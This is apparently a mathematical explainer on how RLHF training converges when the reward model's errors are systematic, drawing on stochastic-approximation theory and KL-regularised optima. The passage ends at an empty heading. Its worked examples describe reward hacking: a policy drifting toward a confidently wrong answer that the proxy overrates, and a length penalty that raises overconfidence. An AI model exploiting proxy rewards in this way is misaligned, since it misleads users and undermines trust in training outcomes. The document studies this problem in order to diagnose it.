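# Convergence of RLHF when the reward signal carries systematic rather than random error

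## What does RLHF optimise, and when is a reward error systematic?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Nobody has a formula for a good response, so developers collect human judgements, fit a second model to predict them, and train the language model to give responses that the second model scores highly. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one part of "post-training", alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

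RLHF trains the language model on predicted scores that are partly wrong. Some of the errors cancel out over many updates. Others push every update in the same direction, so the model can settle on behaviour that its designers would reject, no matter how long it trains. Whether they cancel out depends on what the procedure maximises and how the errors arise.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

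The standard recipe has three stages, which OpenAI described for its InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Developers first take a model that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it on examples of good responses (about 10,000 in the early recipe, according to Lambert's summary). The fine-tuned model is a policy, which gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). This policy is the starting point for later training and is called the reference policy, π_ref.

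The second stage produces a reward model. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One response reads "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second.

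To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives every response a reward r(x, y) and ties the rater's choice to the difference:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the rater is equally likely to pick either. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the rater picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. The reward model is a language model that outputs a single number. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the rater preferred and y_l is the other. The fitted function r̂ is the proxy reward.

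This formula uses only differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves its result unchanged, and the data cannot determine the reward's absolute level. The data also don't show why a response was chosen. The Ramaphosa answer was more accurate than its rival, but also longer and more cautious, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher fits that pair as well as one that scores more accurate answers higher.

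In the third stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

J(π) = E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over prompts x from the training set and responses y that the current policy π generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from its starting point, π_ref. For one prompt it equals the sum over all responses of π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], and the objective averages this over prompts. It is zero when π and π_ref agree, and it grows large when π gives much probability to responses that π_ref almost never produces.

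KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A policy that began with three equally likely responses and ends up always giving the same one has moved log 3, or about 1.1 nats. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, can move further. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) puts it at about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. The KL coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat. At β = 0.1, a move of 6 nats has to raise the proxy reward by at least 0.6 to offset the penalty. Many recent recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty, according to Lambert.

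RLHF usually maximises this objective with a policy gradient method. The program samples responses, scores them, and subtracts a baseline such as the average score for that prompt. It then changes the model's parameters to make responses above the baseline more probable and those below it less probable, in proportion to the gap, and repeats the process with the updated policy. None of these steps uses the true quality of a response. The baseline reduces the variance of the updates without changing their average direction. The most common version in RLHF, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how much a single update can change the policy.

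### Three kinds of reward error

Let r*(x, y) be the true reward, the score that response y to prompt x deserves by the designers' standard. The error in the proxy reward r̂ is e(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y), which is positive where the proxy overrates a response. The same error on every response to a prompt does no harm, because training only compares responses with one another. The errors that matter favour some responses over others, and they differ in which step would have to be repeated to get a different error.

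*Scoring noise* is error that changes each time the same text is scored. A language model judge that samples its verdicts may give the same essay a 6 and then an 8. An ordinary reward model has practically no scoring noise, because once its parameters are fixed, it always gives the same text the same score.

*Finite-sample error* arises by chance from the particular comparisons and random training choices used to produce a reward model, so it changes when another reward model is trained.

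*Built-in error* comes from the labels or the form of the model, and it recurs in every new reward model, no matter how many comparisons of the same kind that model is trained on.

Zero-mean scoring noise is fully random error. The other two errors are systematic for the policy being trained, because e stays a fixed function of prompt and response throughout the run.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and π_ref gives each a third of the time. Response A is correct and brief, with a true reward of 1.0. Response B is correct but padded, with a true reward of 0.6. Response C is confident and wrong, with a true reward of 0.

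In the first case, each scoring adds fresh noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If each response is scored once, C beats A about 24% of the time. Averaging 100 scorings reduces the standard deviation of the noise on each response to 0.1. The chance that C beats A then falls below one in a trillion, and A and B, whose true scores are closer, are ranked wrongly only about 0.2% of the time.

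In the second case there is no noise, only a fixed error of −0.1 on A, +0.1 on B and +1.2 on C.

| Response | True reward | Average of 100 scores, fresh noise | Fixed error | Average of 100 scores, fixed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, brief | 1.0 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| B: correct, padded | 0.6 | 0.6 ± 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.7 |
| C: confident, wrong | 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | +1.2 | 1.2 |

A million further scorings would leave the last column as it is.

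Policy training does this averaging automatically because every update pools many samples. Under fresh noise the average baseline at the start is 0.53, so the average update makes A (0.47 above the baseline) more probable, B very slightly more probable, and C less probable. Under the fixed error the baseline is 0.93, so the average update makes C (0.27 above the baseline) more probable and both correct responses less probable. The KL penalty does not counteract this first step because its gradient is zero while the policy still equals π_ref.

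A fixed error does not have to reverse the ranking like this. Gao and colleagues analyse a case where the error is statistically independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then still raises the true reward, but by less than the scores suggest. If the error and the true reward have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. Overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, cannot occur in this case, though Gao and colleagues did observe it in training. It requires some of the highest-scoring responses, like C, to be bad. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average over its training comparisons and still give some bad responses very high scores, because the trained policy may produce text that was rare or absent in those comparisons.

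### Why an accident of sampling counts as systematic

Finite-sample error is random in the statistical sense. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the fitted parameters scatter around the correct ones from one dataset to the next, and the scatter shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons. But the policy trains against one reward model fitted to one dataset, so anything that model overrates stays overrated at every update.

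Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. This spread reflects only the randomness of training, and training each model on a new set of comparisons would presumably widen it.

They also simulated the consequences in a problem with three responses. They drew 1,000 sets of noisy reward estimates around fixed true rewards and optimised a policy against each set. In 39% of the draws, the resulting policy did worse than the uniform policy it started from. When the optimiser also used the variance of each estimate and moved less towards uncertain responses, the figure fell to 0.15%. The 0.15% is a best case because the simulation supplied the exact variances, which have to be estimated for a real reward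 model.

Averaging helps against finite-sample error only if it is done across several reward models rather than across repeated scorings by one model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) with 25 reward models for each task and model size, made by fine-tuning five times from each of five pretraining runs. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but on both summarisation and dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Combining five models gave more robust results than relying on one.

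Some errors survived averaging because all the reward models in the ensemble shared them. For example, assistants trained for helpfulness against the combined score still overused formulaic answer formats. These shared errors could be systematic, but they could also come from chance patterns in the preference data, since all the models for a given task learned from the same dataset. Only new comparisons could distinguish the two.

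### Errors that more data does not remove

Part of the systematic error comes from the basic Bradley–Terry model's assumption that all raters share one underlying reward. Liu and colleagues note that when raters differ in values or expertise, fitting a single reward can bias the estimate. In that case, researchers first have to decide whose reward the model should estimate.

Labels can also carry a bias that has little to do with the responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained stress may favour answers that offer immediate reassurance. Suppose this happens in a fifth of the labels and adds 15 percentage points to the chance that the reassuring answer wins. A pair that should split 50–50 then splits 53–47, and a reward model that fits those labels exactly gives the reassuring answer a reward about 0.12 higher.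 Collecting more labels from the same workforce makes the estimate of this difference more precise but does not remove it.

The bias can arise even if raters do not influence one another. Shared conditions also reduce the information in the data. In the paper's hypothetical example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has yet measured the effect in RLHF data.

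Correcting a known bias in the reward can fail. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*, many different reward functions explain the same preferences, whatever the sample size. A reward model may therefore credit several features that tend to accompany quality, and correcting for one leaves the policy free to exploit the rest. The researchers trained a small Llama model against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. At the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether its answers were correct. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Runs without the penalty didn't show these changes, so the penalty caused them.

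Whether the pressure moved from length to confidence is less certain. Confidence rose little compared with the loss of accuracy. The length penalty is also a fixed function of the response and penalises useful words as much as padding, so some of the lost accuracy may come from this new error rather than from the policy exploiting an old one more. An ordinary benchmark would not settle this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that overshoots or shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. The test has to include responses from the policy after training.

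## Where does a gradient method settle when its gradients are biased?

Each RLHF update moves the policy's parameters a small step in a direction estimated from a random batch of responses. Methods like this belong to stochastic approximation, a branch of statistics about reaching a target through repeated noisy measurements. Its theorems show why random error averages out over a long run and where a run with systematic error ends.

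### Following the average update

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, started the field with problems like this one. An experimenter wants to find the dose of a drug at which half of all subjects respond, but each trial shows only whether one subject responded. The experimenter starts from a guess, lowers the dose after a response and raises it after a non-response:

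xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ(0.5 − yₙ),

where yₙ is 1 for a response and 0 otherwise, and aₙ is the step size. Two conditions on the steps make the dose converge to the right one from any starting guess. The steps must add up to infinity, so that the method can travel any distance from a bad start. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise adds only a finite amount of variance. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions. (Robbins and Monro used a slightly stronger form of the first condition and also assumed that the measurements are bounded.)

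Suppose the laboratory wrongly records a tenth of all non-responses as responses. The method converges just as reliably, but to the dose at which 44% of subjects respond, because at that dose half of the records show a response.

The modern way to see this is to split each update into its average and the rest:

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + aₙ₊₁[h(θₙ) + Δₙ₊₁].

Let θ be the parameters, h(θ) the average update at θ, and Δ the difference between the current batch's update and that average. As the step sizes shrink, the parameters follow the differential equation dθ/dt = h(θ), where time t is the sum of the step sizes so far. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2024) describes the iterates (the successive values of θ) as an Euler approximation, which solves such an equation in short straight moves. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics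 in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that the accumulated effect of the Δ terms vanishes late in the run. Convergence then requires that the equation lead to the same resting point from every start and that the iterates stay bounded, which is often the harder condition to prove.

This argument does not require h to be the gradient of the objective the designers care about. If h is that gradient plus a bias b, the method stops where the gradient equals −b. *Second-Moment Stochastic Approximation Methods* (2026) gives a minimal example, which minimises x²/2 without noise, starting at the optimum, x = 0, with a constant bias ε and steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. After t steps x equals −ε · t/(t + 1), so nine steps take it 90% of the way to −ε. Shrinking the steps does not prevent this, because their sum is still infinite and the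 method can therefore leave the optimum as easily as a bad starting point.

### The gradient bias in RLHF

Let J*(θ) be the RLHF objective with the true reward r* in place of the proxy r̂, KL penalty included. The gradient of an average reward under the policy is E[r ∇log π], where ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of response y fastest. Subtracting the true gradient from the proxy gradient cancels the KL terms and leaves

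b(θ) = E[e ∇log π].

For each prompt, ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses, because their probabilities always sum to 1. The gradient bias is therefore a covariance:

b(θ) = Eₓ[Cov(e, ∇log π)],

where the covariance is over responses that the current policy gives to prompt x.

A reward error does not bias the gradient if it is the same for every response to a prompt or if it is fresh zero-mean noise, because in both cases its covariance with ∇log π is zero. The noise does make the updates more variable. A fixed error biases the gradient only to the extent that it varies among the responses the policy currently produces.

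The bias b is the gradient of the policy's average reward error, E[e]. Training therefore raises the error wherever that is easier than raising the true reward. With a fixed reward model, RLHF amounts to an unbiased method applied to the wrong objective, the proxy reward, and it stops at the stationary points of that objective.

The size of the bias has a simple limit. Let F be the Fisher matrix, the average of ∇log π times its own transpose. Its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, measures how strongly the policy's responses change when the parameters move in the most sensitive direction. In any direction u of length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the covariance of e with u · ∇log π to the product of their standard deviations, and the second of these is at most √λ_max. Hence

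‖b‖ ≤ sd(e) · √λ_max,

where sd(e) is the standard deviation of the error within a prompt, under the current policy.

The earlier three-response example illustrates the bound. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0, with fixed errors of −0.1, +0.1 and +1.2. Each response has its own parameter and a probability proportional to the exponential of that parameter. All three start equally likely.

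| Parameter | True gradient | Gradient bias | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.156 | −0.167 | −0.011 |
| B | +0.022 | −0.100 | −0.078 |
| C | −0.178 | +0.267 | +0.089 |

The standard deviation of the error is 0.57 and λ_max is 1/3, which limits the bias vector to a length of 0.33. The bias vector has exactly this length, so the bound cannot be tightened in general. The true gradient has length 0.24 and points mostly in the opposite direction, so the first average update lowers the true reward.

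### A floor that smaller steps do not lower

How far from the optimum can a bias of a given size leave the method? Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, answer this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which minimises a function f by stepping against a noisy estimate of its gradient. For RLHF, f is −J*. They assume that the bias satisfies

‖b(θ)‖² ≤ m‖∇f(θ)‖² + ζ², with 0 ≤ m < 1,

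at every θ. The first term allows a bias that shrinks as the true gradient shrinks. The second allows a bias that remains when the true gradient is zero.

They also assume that f is smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the noise has variance at most σ² and the learning rate η is at most 1/L, one step changes f on average by no more than

−(η/2)(1 − m)‖∇f‖² + (η/2)ζ² + (η²/2)Lσ².

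This is their version of the descent lemma, the standard tool for proving that gradient steps make progress. The first term is the guaranteed progress, the second is the possible damage from bias, and the third is the damage from noise. Halving the step size η cuts the damage from noise to a quarter, but it halves both the progress and the damage from bias, so their ratio stays the same. Once ‖∇f‖² has fallen to about ζ²/(1 − m), the lemma guarantees no further progress, however small the steps.

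To turn this into a distance from the best value f_min, Ajalloeian and Stich use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, ‖∇f‖² ≥ 2μ(f − f_min) for some μ > 0. It means that the slope can be small only near the minimum value. After T steps the expected gap is then at most

(1 − ημ(1 − m))ᵀ × (initial gap) + ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)) + ηLσ²/(2μ(1 − m)).

More steps remove the first term and smaller steps reduce the third. The middle term is the error floor, which depends on neither.

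For f(x) = x²/2, L and μ are both 1. If the gradient has a constant bias of 0.5 and noise of variance 1, the average update is zero at x = −0.5, where f = 0.125, which equals ζ²/(2μ). Noise keeps x moving around that point with variance η/(2 − η), which adds half that variance to the average loss.

| Learning rate | Loss from bias | Loss from noise | Total | Steps to remove 99% of the initial distance from −0.5 |
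|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.0263 | 0.1513 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.0025 | 0.1275 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.0003 | 0.1253 | 4,603 |

Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the loss from noise about tenfold, but training takes about ten times as long and the loss from bias stays at 0.125. Averaging 100 gradients at each step would also reduce the noise but not the bias.

Ajalloeian and Stich ran a similar test on a harder quadratic function with ten variables, adding constant biases of 0.001 and 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.01. The smaller bias visibly changed where the runs ended only when there was no noise; noise of variance 1 hid its effect. Noise in a training curve can likewise hide the error floor caused by bias until the learning rate falls.

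The bound on the gradient cannot be improved under these assumptions. Ajalloeian and Stich construct a bias that meets their condition and for which ‖∇f‖² = ζ²/(1 − m) at every fixed point. A particular bias may do less harm, but proving that requires knowing more about the bias than its size.

### When a biased gradient still reaches the optimum

If ζ is zero, the floor disappears. For example, when several computers train one model, they can communicate less by sending only the largest components of each gradient. This introduces a bias, but the bias shrinks with the gradient. When Ajalloeian and Stich trained an image classifier with only 1% of the components, it reached the same training error as with the full gradient, but more slowly. In RLHF without a KL penalty, a proxy equal to half the true reward would behave similarly, because every update would point the right way but be half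 as long.

The length of the bias is a crude measure of harm. If the proxy tripled the true reward, the bias would be twice as long as the true gradient and would violate Ajalloeian and Stich's condition, yet every update would still point in the right direction. Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023), in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, compare eight published sets of assumptions and propose a weaker one that covers this case. It restricts the inner product of the average update g with the true gradient:

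∇f · g ≥ q‖∇f‖² − c, with q > 0,

together with a limit on the average squared length of the noisy updates. The squared gradient then falls to a floor of c/q, plus a term proportional to the learning rate. Ajalloeian and Stich's assumptions correspond to q = (1 − m)/2 and c = ζ²/2, which gives their floor again.

Six of the eight earlier sets have c = 0 when written this way. They require every average update to have a positive component along the true gradient, which suits compression but not a fixed reward error. In the three-response example, the first average update has a negative inner product with the true gradient, so c must be positive.

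Some methods accept bias to reduce noise. Driggs, Liang and Schönlieb (2020), in *On Biased Stochastic Gradient Estimation*, study methods that reuse gradients from earlier steps. The old gradients introduce a bias, but it fades as the parameters settle, and the reduction in noise can make training faster. Accepting bias is less worthwhile when it does not fade, especially at low learning rates. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) applies the theory to preference training for reasoning models and finds that the error added per step is the squared bias plus ηL times the variance. The two count equally when ηL = 1, but when ηL = 0.01, removing one unit of squared bias reduces the error as much as removing 100 units of variance.

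### The floor in reinforcement learning

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, derive an error floor for language models trained by policy gradient on a learned reward. They split the reward error into a fixed part of size at most B and zero-mean noise, and assume that ∇log π has norm at most M. The final gap to the best achievable reward then contains a term proportional to M²B², which neither longer training nor a smaller learning rate reduces. The noise adds a term proportional to the learning rate.

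Their experiments trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to write solutions to machine-learning competitions. Running each solution takes a lot of computation, so a copy of the model from before this training predicted the result instead. On competitions held out from training, the larger model's average leaderboard percentile was 9.6 before training, 16.1 after training on predictions alone, and 18.8 after training on real results.

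Yang and colleagues then actually ran about a tenth of the groups of solutions. Simply mixing these results with the predictions gave a score of 16.8. Using them to correct the bias raised the score to 19.4, while using them only to reduce the noise gave 18.0. This order fits the theory, but the scores do not measure a floor. Both corrections together gave 21.6, which was higher than the score from training on real results. The theorem promises at best the same optimum, so some of the runs had probably not reached their limits.

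The bias correction adjusts predicted scores with a curve that never reverses their order, so it cannot fix a wrong ranking. In the three-response example, where the wrong answer C has the highest proxy reward, the best-fitting curve would give all three responses the same score of 0.53, which would stop the harmful updates but leave nothing to learn from.

### Shrinking steps and complicated objectives

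The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition rules out poor local optima, which a neural network's objective may well have. Tadić and Doucet (2017), in *Asymptotic Bias of Stochastic Gradient Search*, do not assume this condition. They assume that the step sizes shrink towards zero but sum to infinity, and that the noise averages out. The bias may vary, but its long-run size is at most δ.

Their Theorem 2.1 has three parts, with sharper results for smoother objectives. If the gradient changes at a limited rate within any bounded region, the parameters end up within some distance of a set of points where slightly disturbed gradient descent could circulate indefinitely, and that distance shrinks to zero as δ does. If the objective can be differentiated more times than it has parameters, which for a language model would mean billions of times, the limiting gradient norm is at most a constant times a power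 of δ.

The third part covers real-analytic objectives, which equal their own Taylor series near every point. Networks built from smooth functions such as exponentials usually satisfy this, while networks with sharp kinks do not. In the limit,

- the gradient norm is at most a constant times δ^(1/2),
- the objective is within a constant times δ of its value at some stationary point (a point where the true gradient is zero), and
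- the parameters are within a constant times δʳ of a stationary point, for some r between 0 and 1.

The exponent r matters when the objective is flat near its optimum. With f(x) = x⁴/4 and a constant bias of 0.001, the method stops where x³ = −0.001, at x = −0.1. The parameter is off by 100 times the bias although the loss is only 0.000025, so a small error in the objective can accompany a large error in the parameters. Under the theorem, the nearby stationary point may also be a saddle point or a poor local optimum, so a small δ does not ensure a good policy.

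Tadić and Doucet apply the result to a policy gradient method for problems in which actions have delayed consequences. The method multiplies an action's credit for an outcome by a factor λ < 1 for each step of delay. This reduces noise but creates a bias of order 1 − λ. For analytic policies, the three limits above hold with 1 − λ in place of δ, so the designer can make them as small as desired by moving λ towards 1. According to Tadić and Doucet, earlier work had not even guaranteed that the long-run error vanishes as λ approaches 1.

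*Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR* (2026) distinguishes two cases in control theory. A method can reach the optimum when more data or a finer approximation can drive the bias to zero, but when the perturbation has a fixed size, the general guarantee is only that the method reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum. RLHF has no comparable setting that shrinks the error in a fixed reward model.

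### Biased critics

Reinforcement learning has long used learned estimates in place of exact values. In an actor-critic method, such as the usual form of PPO in RLHF, a second model called the critic predicts how much reward will follow an action, and the policy (the actor) learns from those predictions. *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling* (2025) notes that a biased critic biases the policy gradient proportionally, as long as the gradient of the policy is bounded.

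Petit, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2019), in *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods*, bound the mean squared error of the gradient when the method samples several actions in each state. Part of the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of actions. The rest is at most the critic's mean squared error times the largest squared length of ∇log π, and sampling more actions does not reduce it. They measured the error on a simulated pole-balancing task, using up to 512 sampled actions per state. It fell as predicted and then levelled off above zero.

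Petit and colleagues also note that a bias can speed up progress or slow it down. To first order, a step changes the true objective by η(‖∇J*‖² + ∇J* · b), so a bias that points partly along the true gradient helps for a while. In the example with f(x) = x²/2, without noise and starting at x = 2 with a learning rate of 0.1, the biased run has a loss of 0.0001 after 15 steps, compared with 0.085 for the unbiased run. The biased run then passes the optimum and its loss settles at 0.125, while the unbiased run's loss goes to zero. Fast early improvement in the true reward is therefore no evidence that the bias is harmless.

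Saddle points are a separate difficulty, since the gradient vanishes there even though better policies are nearby. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *On the Second-Order Convergence of Biased Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove that biased policy gradient and actor-critic methods can escape them and reach approximate local maxima. Their proof requires control over the bias from cutting off long sequences of actions, which longer sequences reduce, and the bias from the critic's errors, which more training of the critic reduces. In RLHF, neither remedy removes the reward error e, because the critic learns to predict the proxy reward, so even a perfect critic would reproduce e exactly.

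### Assumptions that RLHF may break

All these floors depend on a bound on the bias that holds throughout training, but the bias depends on which responses the policy gives. Suppose the reward model overrates one response by 100 and is right about all the others. If the reference policy gives that response one time in a million, the standard deviation of the error is 0.1. If training raises that probability to one half, the standard deviation rises to 50. An estimate of ζ from the reference policy's responses would be far too low for the later policy. When responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so e is always bounded, but the bound may be too large to be useful.

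The constant μ can also become very small during training. In the three-response example without a KL penalty, the starting policy satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with μ up to about 0.06. If training then gives C a probability of 99.8% and each correct response 0.1%, μ can be at most 0.000002. The policy is now nearly the worst possible, but the true gradient is almost zero because the policy so rarely produces a correct response to learn from. The gradient bias is also tiny. A small gradient bias or a small true gradient at the end of training is therefore not evidence of a good policy.

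Finally, the iterates have to stay in a bounded region. Tadić and Doucet state their limits only for runs that do, with constants that depend on the region. Ajalloeian and Stich show that even a bounded bias can make the iterates diverge. Their example uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic near its minimum at zero and has a slope of 1 or −1 further out. A constant bias of −2 is larger in magnitude than any slope of this loss. At any x above 1, the estimated gradient is 1 − 2 = −1, so every step moves x further from the minimum, and smaller steps only slow the divergence.

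The three-response policy behaves similarly without a KL penalty. Its parameter for C keeps growing relative to the other two, and the policy approaches always answering C. The parameters diverge, but the loss of true reward stays finite because the true reward cannot fall below zero in this example. A positive KL coefficient keeps the differences between the three parameters finite, because the penalty eventually outweighs any fixed advantage in proxy reward. In a neural network, the penalty restrains the response probabilities but not necessarily the parameters, since many parameter settings can produce the same probabilities.

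## Which policy does RLHF converge to when the reward is fixed but wrong?

The error floors for biased gradients limit how far from the true optimum a run can end, but not in which direction, because they use only the size of the bias. When the reward model is frozen, the biased gradient is the exact gradient of the proxy objective Ĵ, which is the average proxy reward minus the KL penalty. Training therefore moves toward the optimum of Ĵ, which a short formula gives exactly.

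### The optimum of the proxy objective

For a single prompt, the objective is the average of r̂(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the policy's responses. Now define a second policy,

π̂(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Ẑ,

where Ẑ is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r̂(y) and substituting the result into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

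Ĵ(π) = β log Ẑ − β · KL(π ‖ π̂).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π̂ is the only optimum. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same identity to recast reinforcement learning as minimising the distance to a target policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula with a Lagrange multiplier and calls the result an exponential tilt of the original policy.

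With the true reward in place of the proxy, the same steps give π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r*(y)/β). An error in the reward moves the target from π* to π̂. Longer training or less noisy updates only bring the policy closer to π̂.

### How an error changes the odds

Comparing the two formulas for any pair of responses y and y′ gives

π̂(y)/π̂(y′) = [π*(y)/π*(y′)] · exp((e(y) − e(y′))/β).

If the reward errors on two responses differ by Δ, their odds under the policy change by a factor of exp(Δ/β). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets this reweighting as a form of Bayesian updating, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r̂/β) as the evidence. Under this interpretation, a reward error is false evidence, and a smaller β gives it more weight.

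Suppose two responses should be equally likely, but the proxy overrates one of them by 1 relative to the other.

| β | Factor on the odds | Probability of the overrated response (should be 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.9999998% |

The same thing happens in the earlier three-response example, where the wrong answer C has the highest proxy reward. The average true reward under π_ref is 0.53.

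| β | Probability of C under π* | Probability of C under π̂ | Average true reward of π* | Average true reward of π̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 43% | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 77% | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | below 0.000001% | 99.7% | 1.00 | 0.002 |

Lowering β improves the policy trained on the true reward but worsens the one trained on the proxy. At all three values of β, RLHF on this proxy produces a worse policy than no RLHF.

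A wrong reward can also leave the policy where it started. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a problem with three responses in which the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward. The best fit to the comparisons gives every response the same score, so the tilt has no effect and training ends at π_ref for any β. Direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, finds the right policy in this problem. In the example with A, B and C, a constant reward would keep the average true reward at 0.53. Training would bring no improvement, but it would do less harm than training on the proxy that overrates C.

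### How much can an error of limited size cost?

The same identity holds for J*, the objective with the true reward, with π* as the target. It gives the exact cost of ending at π̂ instead:

J*(π*) − J*(π̂) = β · KL(π̂ ‖ π*).

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proves that this equality holds for any policy, not only π̂, and uses it to decide which comparisons are most worth collecting.

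Now suppose that the error never exceeds ε in size. To bound the divergence, introduce the error gradually. Let π_s be the policy proportional to π* · exp(s · e/β), so that π_s moves from π* to π̂ as s goes from 0 to 1. Differentiating the logarithm of its normalising sum twice gives the variance of e/β under π_s, and integrating back gives

KL(π̂ ‖ π*) = (1/β²) ∫₀¹ s · Var_s(e) ds,

where Var_s(e) is the variance of the error under π_s. A quantity that stays between −ε and ε has a variance of at most ε², and the integral of s from 0 to 1 is one half. Multiplying by β gives

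J*(π*) − J*(π̂) ≤ ε²/(2β).

With reward errors of at most 0.1 and β = 0.1, the loss from those errors is at most 0.05. Halving the errors cuts this bound to a quarter, while halving β doubles it. The bound's constant cannot be improved when the errors are small compared with β. For example, if π* puts half its probability on responses overrated by 0.01 and half on responses underrated by 0.01, the actual loss at β = 0.1 is within 1% of the bound.

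For large errors, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. Replacing r* by r̂ changes the objective of any policy by at most ε. Making that replacement for π* and reversing it for π̂ changes the objective by at most 2ε in total, whatever β is. This bound is smaller than the first when β is below ε/4. In the three-response example, the errors run from −0.1 to 1.2. Subtracting their midpoint, which does not change the optimal policy, leaves errors of at most 0.65 in magnitude.

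| β | Actual cost in J* | ε²/(2β) | 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 1.06 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 4.23 | 1.3 |

Even if π̂ scores almost as well as π* on J*, it can still be a poor policy, because a large β keeps π* itself close to π_ref. At β = 1, even the exact reward leaves the wrong answer C with a probability of 18%.

The square in the bound helps when the error comes from too little data, because the square of such an error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that its method needs about twice as much data to halve a small remaining gap in the regularised objective, compared with four times as much in the standard analysis without a KL penalty. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward and that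 π_ref produces varied enough responses for accuracy on them to carry over to others. The theorem therefore covers finite-sample error but not built-in error.

A uniform limit ε is also a strong assumption, since the error may be much larger on responses unlike the reward model's training data.

### As the KL coefficient goes to zero

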